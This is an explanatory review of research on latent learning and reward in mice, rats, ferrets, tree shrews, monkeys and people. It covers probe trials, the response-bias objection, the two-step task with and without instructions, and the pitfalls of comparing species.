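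A mouse counted as expert when its d′ exceeded 2 and its false alarm rate stayed below 50% for at least 100 trials. The seven mice needed an average of 4,728 trials to meet this standard on reinforced trials, but only 1,765 trials of training to meet it on probes. At 400 trials a day, that is about twelve days compared with four or five. Someone looking only at the reinforced scores would have thought for about a week that the mice hadn't worked out the task.

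### Were some mice simply slower?

The mice also differed less from one another on the probes. The quickest mouse became expert after 2,187 trials and the slowest after 8,838 when judged by reinforced trials, but the range was 1,348 to 2,332 when judged by probes. According to the paper's abstract, context, not "smartness", is the major source of individual variability.

Some of this narrowing is expected, because finishing times have less room to spread when the process finishes sooner. The standard deviation was 43% of the mean on reinforced trials and 20% on probes, so the relative spread fell by about half. That is still a large change, but smaller than the raw ranges suggest. Seven mice is also a small sample for a claim about individual differences.

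Kuchibhotla and colleagues support the claim with a mathematical model in which they varied one feature at a time over the values that fitted individual mice. Varying the effect of context could produce 99.7% of the largest deviation seen among the mice, compared with 74.8% for the learning rate and 70.8% for the starting conditions. Each percentage shows only how much difference that feature could make by itself, so the three aren't shares of a total. Differences in learning rate may also have contributed a good deal.

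### A lever, a food cup and two ferrets

The tube itself might have caused the errors. A thirsty mouse may lick at a water tube in front of its mouth at the slightest prompt, and removing the tube removes the temptation. Kuchibhotla and colleagues reply that the mice seldom licked between tones, even when the tube was there. But the tube could still add to the urge to lick after a tone, so they also trained mice to press a lever. In this version the tube appeared only briefly, to deliver water after a correct press, and reinforced and probe trials looked the same until then. The mice pressed after 95.3% of targets and 80.0% of foils on reinforced trials, and after 86.5% of targets and 37.5% of foils on probe trials. The effect was still present, though smaller than in the licking version.

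The rats moved freely and did not have to do anything to earn their food. Pellets followed a tone played by itself, but not the same tone if a light had come on shortly before it. The researchers measured how much of the five seconds after the tone each rat spent with its head in the food cup. Over the second to fifth days of training, six rats averaged 61.2% of that time after the tone alone and 50.1% after the light and tone. On probe tests, with no food, the figures were 70.1% and 31.0%. The rats took three to eight days to become expert as measured in the reinforced sessions, and two or three as measured in the probes.

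Temptation is less of a concern in this experiment because the cup was always there. The rats also went to it slightly more after the tone that predicted food, though the increase was within the noise, so they had not just lost interest. But each probe test had only four trials and took place four hours before the day's training rather than during it. Time of day, hunger or freshness could have helped the rats, although they had had less training by each test than by the session it was compared with.

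Two older rat experiments, which the researchers reanalysed, had probe tests only at the end of training, so they show that reward can lower a trained animal's score but not that the animals had known the rule for days. In the more interesting experiment, eight rats had learned to press a lever for sugar water, and then that a tone meant a shock unless a light came before it. Rats press less when they are frightened. On the probe test, with no shocks, they pressed more after the safe combination than they had in training, and about the same after the dangerous tone. Better discrimination meant more pressing, so a general reluctance to act without a reward or shock can't explain the result.

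The two ferrets learned to tell trains of clicks apart by their rate, such as 4 clicks a second from 24. Both did much better on probe trials early in training. Because there were only two ferrets and the researchers followed only one throughout its training, the result is useful but limited evidence that the effect isn't confined to rodents.

### The objection from response bias

A higher d′ doesn't necessarily mean that the subject is making better use of what it has learned. Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, adapted the mouse task for people and proposed a different explanation. Participants saw twelve computer-generated figures, one at a time, and had to learn by trial and error which six to press a button for. A correct press earned two cents, a wrong one lost two, and not pressing brought neither money nor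 information. Five blocks of 36 trials without feedback interrupted the training, and participants were told to keep responding as before.

The 60 people in the analysis did better without feedback, with d′ rising by an average of 0.47 compared with the previous 36 trials. It fell by 0.15 when the feedback returned, though only the second of the two experiments showed this clearly. The analysis excluded another 25 volunteers who had not reached a minimum score, so the result applies to people who learned the task.

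Unlike the mice, the people also lost hits. Hits fell by 8 percentage points and false alarms by 15. Kurtenbach and colleagues argue that people had simply become less inclined to press. They modelled the probability of a press as

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(Q + b)/τ]).

Q is what the person has learned to expect from the figure on the screen, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain gain. After each press with feedback, Q moves 6% of the way towards the outcome. The bias b is a general urge to press, whatever the figure, and the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. If people had used their knowledge better on probe trials, which gave no feedback, τ should have been lower on those trials. The researchers fitted four versions of the model, letting τ, b, both or neither change between the two kinds of trial. The version in which only b changed fitted best, with a lower urge to press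 on probe trials. Even when both could change, τ did not differ reliably between the two kinds of trial.

A weaker urge to press can raise d′, even though d′ is designed to be independent of such urges, because of the shape of the curve. In this model the *log-odds* of a press, ln[p/(1 − p)], equal (Q + b)/τ. If they are 3.5 for a rewarded figure and 1.5 for an unrewarded one, the person presses 97% and 82% of the time, and d′ is 0.99. If a weaker urge lowers both log-odds by 2.5, to 1 and −1, the person presses 73% and 27% of the time, and d′ is 1.23. This is a quarter higher, although the person has learned nothing and uses the same knowledge in the same way. Most participants began with a tendency to press, which put them on the upper, flatter part of the curve, where d′ understates the difference between the log-odds.

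Kurtenbach and colleagues add that d′ has to be calculated over a run of trials. While someone is learning, a later run will usually give a higher d′ than an earlier one, with or without feedback. This is a fair warning about comparing a probe block with the trials before it, but ongoing learning can't explain why scores fell again after the probe block, as they did in the mice and, less clearly, in the people.

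Their explanation for the urge to press applies well to mice. Pressing is the only way to find out about a figure, so it is more worthwhile when feedback is available. A mouse has a further reason to lick at everything. With the timings in the 2019 task, a mouse that licks at both tones gets a drop of water about every 19 seconds, and a mouse that licks only at the target gets one about every 13. If a mouse can't yet tell which tone is the target, it loses more water by licking less at both than it gains from shorter waits. Kuchibhotla and colleagues concluded from a similar calculation that indiscriminate licking yields the most water early in training. Licking at both tones can therefore be a sensible policy for a mouse that is unsure of the rule, even though it produces false alarms.

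### Can bias explain the mice?

The formula allows a simple test. The difference in log-odds between the two stimuli is (Q₁ − Q₂)/τ, which does not contain b, so a change in bias alone leaves it unchanged. The following figures are this report's calculations from the published averages. The second row uses another set of averages that Kuchibhotla and colleagues give for the same stretch of the tone task (95.8% and 81.6% with reward, 92.8% and 18.7% without).

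| Task | Difference in log-odds, reinforced | Difference in log-odds, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tones, licking | 0.84 | 3.80 |
| Tones, licking, other averages | 1.64 | 4.03 |
| Tones, lever | 1.62 | 2.37 |

In the licking task, the gap between hits and false alarms grows far too much to be explained by a change of bias alone. If the animals had only become less inclined to lick, the drop in false alarms from 81.9% to 15.5% should have come with a drop in hits from 91.3% to about 30%, but hits fell only to 89.1%.

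In the lever task, however, a pure change of bias nearly explains the results. If the log-odds of pressing had dropped by 1.5 for both tones, the mice would have pressed after 82% of targets and 47% of foils. The observed rates were 86.5% and 37.5%, with margins of error of 5.4 and 7.8 points. This casts some doubt on the 2019 interpretation, because the lever task was designed to remove the temptation of the tube. Some of the striking result with the tube may come from the tube itself.

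Even for the licking task, the calculation is less decisive than it looks. It uses group averages, which may not describe any actual mouse, because log-odds, like z, stretch the scale near 0 and 1. It also assumes that mice never have *lapses*, trials on which they fail to lick for reasons unrelated to the tone, such as grooming. Suppose they had a lapse on 8.6% of all trials, with or without the tube. A hit rate of 91.3% would then mean that they licked at practically every target they attended to. The corrected difference in log-odds would be about 5.3 in both conditions, and a change of bias alone would fit all four averages. This fit is weak evidence for the objection, since it adjusts four quantities to match four numbers, but it shows that the averages can't rule the objection out. A proper test would fit each mouse's data trial by trial, with a lapse rate in the model.

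Kuchibhotla and colleagues had compared several explanations in 2019, including a shift in the threshold for licking, which amounts to a change of bias. That shift fitted the learning curves less well than their preferred model, in which a tone produces both a push to lick and a push to hold back, and the presence of reward weakens only the second. In a hypothetical example, both tones push towards licking with a strength of 3, while the target pushes against it with a strength of 1 and the foil with 4.5. Without reward, the net log-odds are 2 and −1.5, so the mouse licks at 88% of targets and 18% of foils. If reward halves the push to hold back, the figures become 92% and 68%. Licking at the foil rises more because the push to hold back was stronger there. This reproduces the pattern in the mice, but the published equation also has no lapse term, so the comparison has the same weakness.

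The disagreement is more about why the mice made errors than about what they knew. A mouse that licks at 89% of targets and 15% of foils can tell the tones apart and has learned which one goes with water. The bias explanation requires that knowledge too. In the version with lapses, the mouse distinguishes the tones just as sharply with the tube in front of it, but its eagerness to lick hides this. On either account, a researcher who used the reinforced score to judge when the mice discovered the task would have been wrong by thousands of trials. The case is weaker for the people, because their improvement was small and a change of bias was enough to produce it.

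### Recording and silencing the auditory cortex

If mice discover the rule long before they follow it, their brains should also change early. In *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, Drieu, Zhu and colleagues looked for this change in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sound. Nature published the paper in 2025, but the details here come from the June 2024 preprint.

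They used the tone task again, with 20 probe trials a day. In eight mice, they could use light to silence the auditory cortex by switching on cells that inhibit their neighbours. Eight control mice got the same light, but it had no effect on their cells. The light came on during 90% of reinforced trials and never during probe trials. The cortex was therefore working normally on probe trials, so any deficit had to come from what the mouse had failed to learn earlier.

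The silenced mice did worse on the probes and on the few reinforced trials without light. Silencing mattered less as training went on, and it made no difference in four mice that were already expert when the researchers first silenced their auditory cortex. Silencing the visual cortex did not impair performance either. The auditory cortex apparently helps a mouse learn the rule but is no longer needed once the mouse has mastered the task.

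The researchers also used a microscope to record thousands of cells in the cortex of five mice as they learned, and of three that only heard the tones. From the first day, the researchers could tell from the cells' activity which tone had sounded, and training did not improve their accuracy. The mice therefore had the information they needed to tell the tones apart, but they still had to find out what the tones meant.

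In the learning mice, a group of 155 cells became active late in the trial, after the mouse had licked at the target. This activity appeared within about 40 hits. It was absent when the mouse heard the target and did not lick, and just as strong on probe trials, when no water came and the mouse licked much less. Drieu and colleagues therefore interpret it as a prediction of reward. It faded once the mice were expert. In other mice, the researchers silenced the cortex just after a lick, when this activity normally occurs, and those mice learned more slowly. Silencing it after false alarms slowed learning more than silencing it after hits, which suggests that the mice learn a good deal from a lick that brings no water.

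A larger group of 704 cells was active when the mouse correctly held back from the foil. Silencing the cortex throughout foil trials produced more false alarms. This gives some support to the 2019 model's assumption that restraint is a separate process from knowing the rule, but it doesn't show that reward weakens restraint.

### Mistakes, or experiments?

Drieu and colleagues then used the reward-prediction cells to sort the errors. The cells should be active when a mouse licks at the foil because it expects water, and quiet when it licks for some other reason. In one mouse, they were active on 101 of 423 false alarms with the tube in place. Across the mice, errors with the cells active were most common early on, while probe scores were still improving, and became rare later. In most of the later errors, the mice seem not to have expected water.

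*Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (OneNeuro Initiative, 2025), a Johns Hopkins University news item, goes further, reporting that the mice learned in 20 to 40 tries and that when they kept making errors, "they were just experimenting".

The first claim fits the appearance of the reward-prediction activity, but it is too strong for the whole task. Activity after a lick to the target tone shows that the mouse expects water. Early in training, the same activity also followed licks to the foil tone, so for a while the mice expected water after both. That agrees with the 2019 probes, in which mice barely distinguished the tones in the first 500 trials. Forty hits may be enough for a mouse to discover that licking after a tone brings water, but it takes several hundred more trials to find out which tone.

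The second claim is only one of several possible explanations. The preprint lists exploration, impulsiveness and disengagement as reasons a mouse might lick without expecting water, and quiet reward-prediction cells are compatible with all of them. To show that a mouse is experimenting, one would want evidence that it licks more at the foil when there is something to find out, such as after a rule change.

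Other work also suggests that part of the learning is quick. Mice that have already learned to lick for water after a sound can learn within a single session to do the same after a touch on one whisker. They already know that licking the spout brings water, so they only have to discover the new cue.

An animal that can't keep itself from licking can also seem to hear poorly. In *Age and Learning Shapes Sound Representations in Auditory Cortex During Adolescence*, adolescent mice were worse than adults at telling sounds apart, especially sounds close in pitch. Reviewers of the work attributed part of the gap to the younger mice licking when they should have held back. A natural next step would be probe trials with the spout removed. If the adolescents then did as well as the adults, their trouble would be mainly with restraint. If they still confused the closest pitches, it would be at least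 partly with telling the sounds apart.

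## One decision task with and without instructions

A mouse has to work out the rule of a task, but experimenters can tell people the rule or withhold it, and measure the difference. The *two-step task*, which the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and his colleagues introduced in 2011, suits this comparison because people who know its structure should choose differently from people who don't.

*A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) describes a typical version. A person first chooses left or right. Left leads to a pink second stage 70% of the time (the *common* transition) and to a blue one 30% of the time (the *rare* transition), while right does the reverse. At the second stage the person chooses again and either gets a reward or doesn't. The chances of reward usually drift from trial to trial, so the person has to keep learning.

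A *model-free* learner repeats its first choice if a reward followed and tends to switch if none did, no matter how it reached the second stage. A *model-based* learner uses its knowledge of the transitions, the "model", to pick the option most likely to lead to the stage that currently pays best. Researchers often treat model-free choice as a form of habit and model-based choice as planning.

### A reward after a rare transition

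Suppose a person chooses left, lands in blue by a rare transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner should choose left again, because left was followed by a reward. A model-based learner should switch to right, because right leads to blue 70% of the time and left only 30%.

Some numbers make the difference clearer. Say every value starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards 1 after a reward. The model-free learner raises the value of left to 0.75 and leaves right at 0.5. The model-based learner raises the value of blue to 0.75, leaves pink at 0.5, and works out what each first choice is worth:

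- left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

There are four kinds of trial, and the two learners disagree after the two that include a rare transition.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, common transition | Repeats | Repeats |
| Reward, rare transition | Repeats | Switches |
| No reward, common transition | Switches | Switches |
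| No reward, rare transition | Switches | Repeats |

Researchers therefore measure how often people repeat their first choice after each kind of trial. The choices look model-free if only the reward matters, and model-based if the effect of the reward depends on the transition (a statistical *interaction*). Healthy adults usually show both effects, and many researchers have concluded that the brain uses both kinds of learning.

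The table can be misleading when one second stage gives rewards much more often than the other. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated purely model-free programs on a task in which the chance of reward stayed at 80% for pink and 20% for blue, and the results still showed the interaction. The programs soon came to prefer left, which usually leads to pink, and repeated it often. Left is also the more likely choice on trials with a reward after a common transition or no reward after a rare one. The programs therefore repeated their choice most often after the same kinds of trial that lead a model-based learner to repeat. Adding the first choice to the analysis removes this false signal, though for some programs the second stage reached must be added too.

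### Nine hundred trials before the explanation

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues simplified the task in *Explicit knowledge of task structure* (2022) so that people could begin it knowing almost nothing. The screen showed four circles. The participant chose the upper or lower central circle with an arrow key, and then a circle on the left or right lit up. Each central circle led to its usual side 80% of the time. Pressing the arrow key for the lit side sometimes turned that circle into a picture of a coin, which meant money. Either one side paid on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, or both paid on 40%. These chances stayed the same for long stretches, then changed without warning.

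Participants knew that the arrow keys worked the screen, that a coin meant money and that they should earn as many rewards as possible. They did four sessions of 300 trials in one day. After the third session, the researchers explained the transitions and the changing rewards to all the patients and to some of the healthy volunteers.

The researchers recruited 204 people in Lisbon and New York: 109 healthy volunteers, 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 49 with other mood and anxiety disorders. Of the healthy volunteers, 42 did a harder version in which the transitions also reversed occasionally. This version was too complex for most of them, and the explanation didn't help. The other 162 people did the version with fixed transitions. The counts below come from a statistical test of whether adding a model-based component helped explain each person's choices. The last column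 leaves out people who were model-based before the explanation.

| Group | Model-based in session 3, from experience alone | Newly model-based in session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers, given the explanation | 10 of 67 (all healthy volunteers) | 21 of 41 |
| Healthy volunteers, not given it | (included above) | 1 of 16 |
| People with OCD | 5 of 46 | 15 of 41 |
| People with mood and anxiety disorders | 12 of 49 | 25 of 37 |

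After 900 trials of experience, about 15% of the healthy volunteers had become model-based, and a single explanation then made about half of the rest model-based. The interaction between reward and transition, measured in log-odds, grew by 0.39 between the first and third sessions and by 1.07 after the explanation. The two groups overlap but aren't identical, because the second figure excludes people who had already become model-based. The comparison with volunteers who got no explanation also suggests that the explanation had a larger effect than experience alone, though that comparison group was small and entirely from Lisbon.

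People in the first session repeated choices that had earned a coin, with no reliable sign that the transition affected their choices. But they pressed the key for the second circle after an average of 399 milliseconds when the usual circle lit up and 514 when the other one did, so they had begun to expect the usual circle. Like the mice on probe trials, they had learned something that their main score didn't show. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) reports a similar gap in a study that tracked people's computer mouse movements.

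The instruction to earn as many rewards as possible may have kept people from becoming model-based on their own by drawing their attention to the link between keys and coins and away from the link between keys and circles. Haste doesn't explain why so few did. When Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues slowed the task down for another 20 volunteers by adding one-second delays, only three were using a model-based strategy after 450 trials. People also stood to gain from the strategy, since those whose choices were more model-based earned more coins.

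About half of the volunteers who heard the explanation still didn't pass the test for model-based choice. They may have misunderstood it, or understood it but kept to a strategy they had practised for 900 trials. Some may have changed too little for the test to detect. Nobody received the explanation at the start, so the experiment can't show whether it would have had the same effect without the practice. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues think the practice may even have helped people understand it.

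Earlier studies with the original task had found less model-based choice in people with OCD. In this study, when participants had to learn from experience, the interaction did not grow in the OCD group, a reliable difference from healthy volunteers. The groups differed less clearly in how many people became model-based (11% with OCD, 15% without). After the task was explained, the model-based component strengthened by similar amounts in both groups (1.22 with OCD, 1.17 without). These patients apparently had more trouble finding out how the task worked than using that knowledge.

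### People who plan with the wrong model

Daw's participants received long instructions and still looked partly model-free. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that such people may be planning with a mistaken idea of the task.

They had set out to study habits, according to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their short account of the work. They found that a reward sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither kind of learning explained. After a series of analyses, they concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task. They then rewrote the instructions as stories in which everything had a cause.

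In one version, the participant is a musician who travels by magic carpet to one of two mountains and plays the flute for genies who live in lamps. A genie in the mood for music pays a gold coin. The story explains why the carpet sometimes ends up at the other mountain and why a genie's interest in music may change. A second version uses spaceships. A later study, *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making*, adapted the carpet instructions and gave participants a tutorial, a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials.

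People who heard these stories chose much more like planners. A common measure is the model-based weight, which runs from 0 for purely model-free choice to 1 for purely model-based choice. According to the 2018 poster of Feher da Silva and Hare's work, the median weight was 0.76 for the carpet version and 0.79 for the spaceship version, compared with 0.39 for Daw's 17 participants. It was 0.27 for the 206 people tested online in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool and colleagues, 2016). Kool's participants also heard a cover story, so a story alone doesn't seem to be enough. But the experiments used different people and settings, so some of the gap may not be due to the instructions.

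A person who plans with the wrong model can easily be mistaken for a partly model-free learner. One of the simulated planners on the poster moved a stage's value 80% of the way towards the outcome after common transitions, but only 20% after rare ones. Suppose pink and blue both start at 0.5 and the planner chooses left. A reward in pink, the common destination, raises pink to 0.9, which puts left ahead of right by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A reward in blue, the rare one, raises blue only to 0.6, which puts left behind by 0.04. Averaged over the two cases, a reward makes the planner more likely to repeat its choice, which the standard analysis counts as model-free learning. With equal learning rates, the two effects would cancel.

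*Humans primarily use model-based inference* reports "little, if any" simple model-free influence on people's choices after the better instructions. *Active inference and the two-step task* confirms the pattern in a separate analysis that includes the same data. However, a group in Madrid repeated the carpet version with 59 people and found a mixture of the two strategies. Excluding everyone who had failed a question about the task did not meaningfully change the result. The new instructions probably make people plan more, but it seems doubtful that they remove model-free choice altogether.

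Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also doubt that confused planning explains their own first session. Their participants repeated rewarded choices from the very first trials, before they had much chance to form a wrong model. The simulated planners with wrong models had also shown a strong interaction, which the real participants lacked. Three models of planners with false beliefs all fitted worse than the standard models. These are good reasons to think that people with no information do start by repeating whatever was just rewarded. The evidence is much weaker for people who have had the original instructions, as Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge.

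### Rewarding the side of the screen

People can also understand a task fully from instructions and still be influenced by reward in a way that makes them do worse. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two colours, drawn on each trial from a set of four. Each colour had its own slowly changing chance of reward, and appeared on the left or right at random. The researchers told participants to ignore the location and required a perfect score on a quiz about the rules before they could begin.

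The clearest evidence comes from trials that offered neither of the two colours from the previous trial. The last outcome gives no information about the new colours, so it shouldn't affect which side a person picks. But people were about four percentage points more likely to pick the same side again after a reward than after no reward. This was true of both halves of a sample of 504 people. One half received abstract instructions, and the other received a story about a wizard buying coloured leaves for a potion.

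The effect is small on any one trial, but people who showed it more strongly were less accurate and earned less money. It persisted when 158 people practised on three consecutive days. It also appeared when the researchers reversed the task, so that location predicted the reward and colour was irrelevant. Another experiment ruled out the possibility that people were only associating the reward with whatever was on the screen when it arrived. Ben-Artzi and colleagues also reanalysed data from 50 people who had done a two-step task with Feher da Silva and Hare's story instructions, and found the same influence of location.

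These participants knew which feature mattered, at least when they took the quiz, but they may not have been able to use that knowledge in every choice. People with lower working memory capacity gave more credit to the irrelevant feature, which fits this explanation. The Madrid experiment offers some further support. When the options stayed in the same places throughout, a reward had a stronger effect on whether participants repeated a choice, although the estimated model-based weight hardly changed.

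### Rats that treated two stages as one

Rats cannot be told that a task has two stages, so they must discover this themselves. In *Learning the structure of the world*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2019) studied how they do it.

Eight rats first learned to press two levers for food. They then learned to press the left lever when a light was steady and the right lever when it blinked. In the two-stage task, each trial began with the light off. Pressing the left lever made the light blink, and pressing the right lever made it shine steadily. The rat could then get food by pressing the lever that matched the light. At any time, food was available after only one of the two light patterns, and it switched between them without warning.

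In the first five sessions, the odds that the rats would repeat their first press were about 40% as high after food as after no food. A rat that understood the task would repeat the press after getting food, since that press had led to the light that was yielding food.

Dezfouli and Balleine explain this by supposing that the rats treated the task as having one stage, in which a single press earns food. A rat that pressed left, saw the blinking light, pressed right and got food would then start the next trial by pressing right, because that press came just before the food. But food always followed two different presses, so repeating the last one meant starting with the wrong lever. Repeating the rewarded press had worked in earlier training, when one press was enough, and that training may have taught the rats to assume the task had one stage.

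Alternatively, the rats may have known there were two stages but not yet learned which lever led to which light. In that case they should have chosen their first lever more or less at random, but they consistently preferred the wrong one. Rats can also learn in a single session which of two levers brings which food, whereas these rats needed more than ten sessions to start making the correct first press. Both points favour the idea that the rats were slow to discover the number of stages.

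Later in training, the rats began to repeat the previous trial's first press if it had led to food. They could have done this without understanding the stages, by learning "left, then right" and "right, then left" as fixed routines and repeating whichever had just worked. So the researchers gave them sessions with rare transitions, in which each lever led to the other lever's usual light on 20% of trials. A rat using only routines should ignore the change, while a rat that knows which lever usually leads to which light should switch levers after a reward that followed a rare transition, as a model-based person does.

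In the last of these sessions, the effect of food on the rats' first press in the next trial depended on the transition, which is evidence that they had learned the two stages. But they also sometimes finished a routine that had just produced food, even when the light showed that the second press would now be wrong. Dezfouli and Balleine compared 536 mathematical models of the rats' choices, and the best one combined knowledge of the stages with fixed routines.

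The evidence for routines is weaker than the evidence for the change in first presses, which three further experiments reproduced without finding any routines. Those experiments had a pause between trials, during which the rats often pressed levers without reward, and this may have broken up the routines. The evidence for planning is also incomplete, because a rat could learn that food under the steady light means "start with right next time" without ever predicting where a lever leads. Even so, it would have to treat the start of a trial as a separate stage, which the rats had not done early on.

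### Calling a patient, a species or a program model-free

A test of planning in the two-step task assumes that the subject knows how the task works. If it doesn't, model-free choice may be the best it can do. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) argue similarly in *Hierarchical Action Control* that an animal or person who fails a test of goal-directed action may be confused or forgetful, so researchers need positive evidence before they call the behaviour a habit.

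For patients, this means checking that they understand the task before attributing a low model-based score to the disorder. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues showed that a difference between patients and healthy people in learning a task can disappear once both groups have had it explained. This doesn't overturn the earlier findings on OCD, because Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues used an easier task, with no choice at the second stage and circles that never moved. A healthy comparison group also has to show the ability that the patients supposedly lack. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, neither patients with damage to the front of the brain nor the two comparison groups showed model-based choice on a two-step task. But the same patients planned less well in a board game, Four-in-a-Row, so the two-step task had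 missed a real impairment.

What researchers conclude about a species depends heavily on how much training the subjects had. If Dezfouli and Balleine had stopped after five sessions, they could have reported that rats don't plan in this task. Other well-trained rats have looked like better planners than people. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes rats that adopted a model-based strategy in a task with 80% and 20% transitions, much like the one used in Lisbon and New York. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* notes that one such study found no model-free choice in rats, and that the rats' longer training may be the reason. A fair claim about either species would include how many trials the subjects had done and what they had been told.

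A researcher can often read a program's code to see whether it stores transitions and plans with them. Its choices alone are a poor guide to whether it plans. Feher da Silva and Hare's simulations included some programs that appeared to plan but couldn't, and others that always planned but appeared not to. Before inferring a program's method from its behaviour, a researcher should run programs known to plan and others known not to on exactly the same task, including some that plan with a wrong model.

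## Comparing species when only people can be told the task

In the two-step task, a short explanation changed how the same people chose. Experimenters who compare people with rats can give such an explanation only to the people. The people usually get a minute of instructions, while the rats get weeks of training by reward. If people and rats then perform differently, the cause may be the species, the instructions or the amount of practice.

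Experimenters can remove the difference in instructions by giving the people no instructions either. Meier and Reinagel (2013) did this with a visual task in *Rats and humans differ in processing collinear visual features*.

### Rats and people looking for a faint patch

Seven rats and four university students had to report whether a small striped patch, the target, was present in the middle of a screen. On some trials, two other striped patches, called *flankers*, appeared on opposite sides of it. Flankers are collinear when they line up with the target like pieces of one broken contour. Collinear flankers had helped people detect a faint target in many earlier studies but had made rats worse at it. Most of those people had received instructions, and their tasks differed from the rats' in other ways too.

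In the new experiment, the students had three buttons and the rats had three ports to lick. The middle one started a trial, and the other two meant "present" and "absent". The researchers told the students to seek a tone that followed correct answers, but didn't tell them that their task was to detect something.

All four students did better with collinear flankers than with other flankers, and all seven rats did worse. The effect was individually reliable in two of the students and six of the rats. The group result is stronger, because if four improvements and seven impairments were distributed at random among the eleven subjects, all four improvements would go to the students only once in 330 times.

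So the two groups did differ, but not only in species. The rats went through five shaping steps over several weeks, starting with a large patch. The students began on the final task and learned it in about 15 minutes. They also saw a much fainter target, for only a tenth of a second, because people in a pilot study had scored close to 100% on the rats' version. With the fainter target, the flankers' contrast was 16 times the target's. Meier and Reinagel tested two of the rats with 16 combinations of target and flanker contrast, and collinear flankers impaired detection in all 16. But the flankers' contrast in those tests was never more than four times the target's, so the tests didn't cover the students' condition.

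### What one puzzled student can show

After the session, three of the four students could describe how they had answered correctly, such as by looking at the space between the flankers. The fourth couldn't, despite scoring above chance, and hadn't noticed any difference in performance between the start and end of the session. This student also did better with collinear flankers. Meier and Reinagel argue that if poor understanding of the task had caused the rats' impairment, this student should have shown the same impairment. This evidence, which they call anecdotal, is weaker than it may sound.

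If only 5% of people who don't understand the task show the human pattern, a researcher who tests one such person will see it 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, seeing the pattern in one person therefore can't rule out a share as low as 5%. If ten such people all showed the pattern, the lower limit on that share would rise to 74%.

Another problem with the survey is that a student could find a cue without being able to describe it. The puzzled student scored above chance, so must have discovered something about what earned the tone. A rat might also misunderstand the task in a way that no student did, for instance by reporting "present" whenever it saw stripes anywhere. That would explain why flankers of all kinds impaired the rats, but not why collinear ones impaired them most, which supports Meier and Reinagel.

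Comparing these students with the people in earlier studies gives a better argument. Collinear flankers helped both the students, who had not been told the task, and the earlier participants, who had, so instructions probably do not produce the human pattern. But this conclusion applies only to people who work the task out, because the researchers excluded a fifth student who never got above chance.

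Training history is harder to dismiss, because the rats may have learned from the large patches to use the area where the flankers later appeared. Meier and Reinagel think this unlikely, since that stage lasted only hundreds of trials and ended months before the test. Putting a few people through the same five steps would be an easy way to check.

### Giving up on uninstructed people

Reinagel's laboratory later tried the same approach with a different task and abandoned it. Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019), in *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, showed 19 rats and 69 people a field of moving dots. Some dots drifted together to the left or right while the rest jumped about at random, and the subject had to respond on the side the drifting dots were moving towards. The first few people had to work out this rule by trial and error, and some never did. From the eighth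 person on, everyone got the same spoken instructions and a demonstration.

When the displays were equally difficult, rats' accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points for each extra second they took to answer, while people's fell by 16.

The instructions kept people in the study who might otherwise never have found out what to do, but they also made the groups less alike. Most people learned within about 250 trials and came for one or two sessions, while the rats had weeks of shaping and then dozens to hundreds of sessions. Learning speed can't be fairly compared under these conditions. Shevinsky and Reinagel were studying decisions after learning, and they analysed a rat's trials only after it had got more than 80% of 200 consecutive easy trials right, which showed that it had discovered the task. Rats that made almost no errors on the clearest displays still showed a rise of 18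 points per second, so occasional hasty guesses don't explain the pattern either.

The study can't isolate the effect of the instructions on people. The first 14 people, a few of whom had no instructions, showed an average fall of 6 points per second, compared with 16 among the 55 who came later. But the later group was also younger on average by design, earned money for each correct answer and could see a leaderboard.

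Monkeys are a better test of the effect of instructions, because they receive no spoken ones. Earlier studies had found that monkeys, like people, are less accurate when they answer slowly. Those studies often timed their trials differently, but their results make it hard to attribute the human pattern to instructions alone. Practice may still matter, since none of the people tested in this experiment had practised as much as the rats.

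### Rats, tree shrews and monkeys with three lights

Comparing animals only with other animals removes the difference in instructions. Mustafar, Harvey and colleagues did this in *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species* (2018). They trained four rats, two macaque monkeys and six tree shrews, small mammals more closely related to primates than rats are. The animals had to choose a flickering light from a row of three by poking a nose or hand into the hole in front of it. Five people did the task with key presses and outperformed all the animals.

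At first, the flickering light was also eight times as bright as the others. The researchers then brightened the steady lights in stages until all three were equal and only the flicker identified the right one. Monkeys reached a ceiling of about 85% correct and tree shrews about 70%. In their first three sessions with equal brightness, when guessing would give 33%, the two monkeys scored 48% and 59%, the tree shrews between 56% and 72%, and the rats between 29% and 36%.

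Earlier research had shown that rats can see a light flicker at this rate. In this experiment, they had probably been choosing the brightest light and had not discovered that flicker mattered. They kept working, and did more trials in total than the monkeys or the tree shrews. But the researchers had restricted their food only lightly, and suggest that the rats may have been content with a reward on one trial in three.

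The rats also relied on their recent rewards, although the correct light moved at random, so the last reward gave no information about the next. With the easiest lights, they went back to the middle hole after 28% of rewarded choices there and 10% of unrewarded ones. With equal brightness, the figures were 7% and 8%. Neither the monkeys nor the tree shrews showed a reliable difference.

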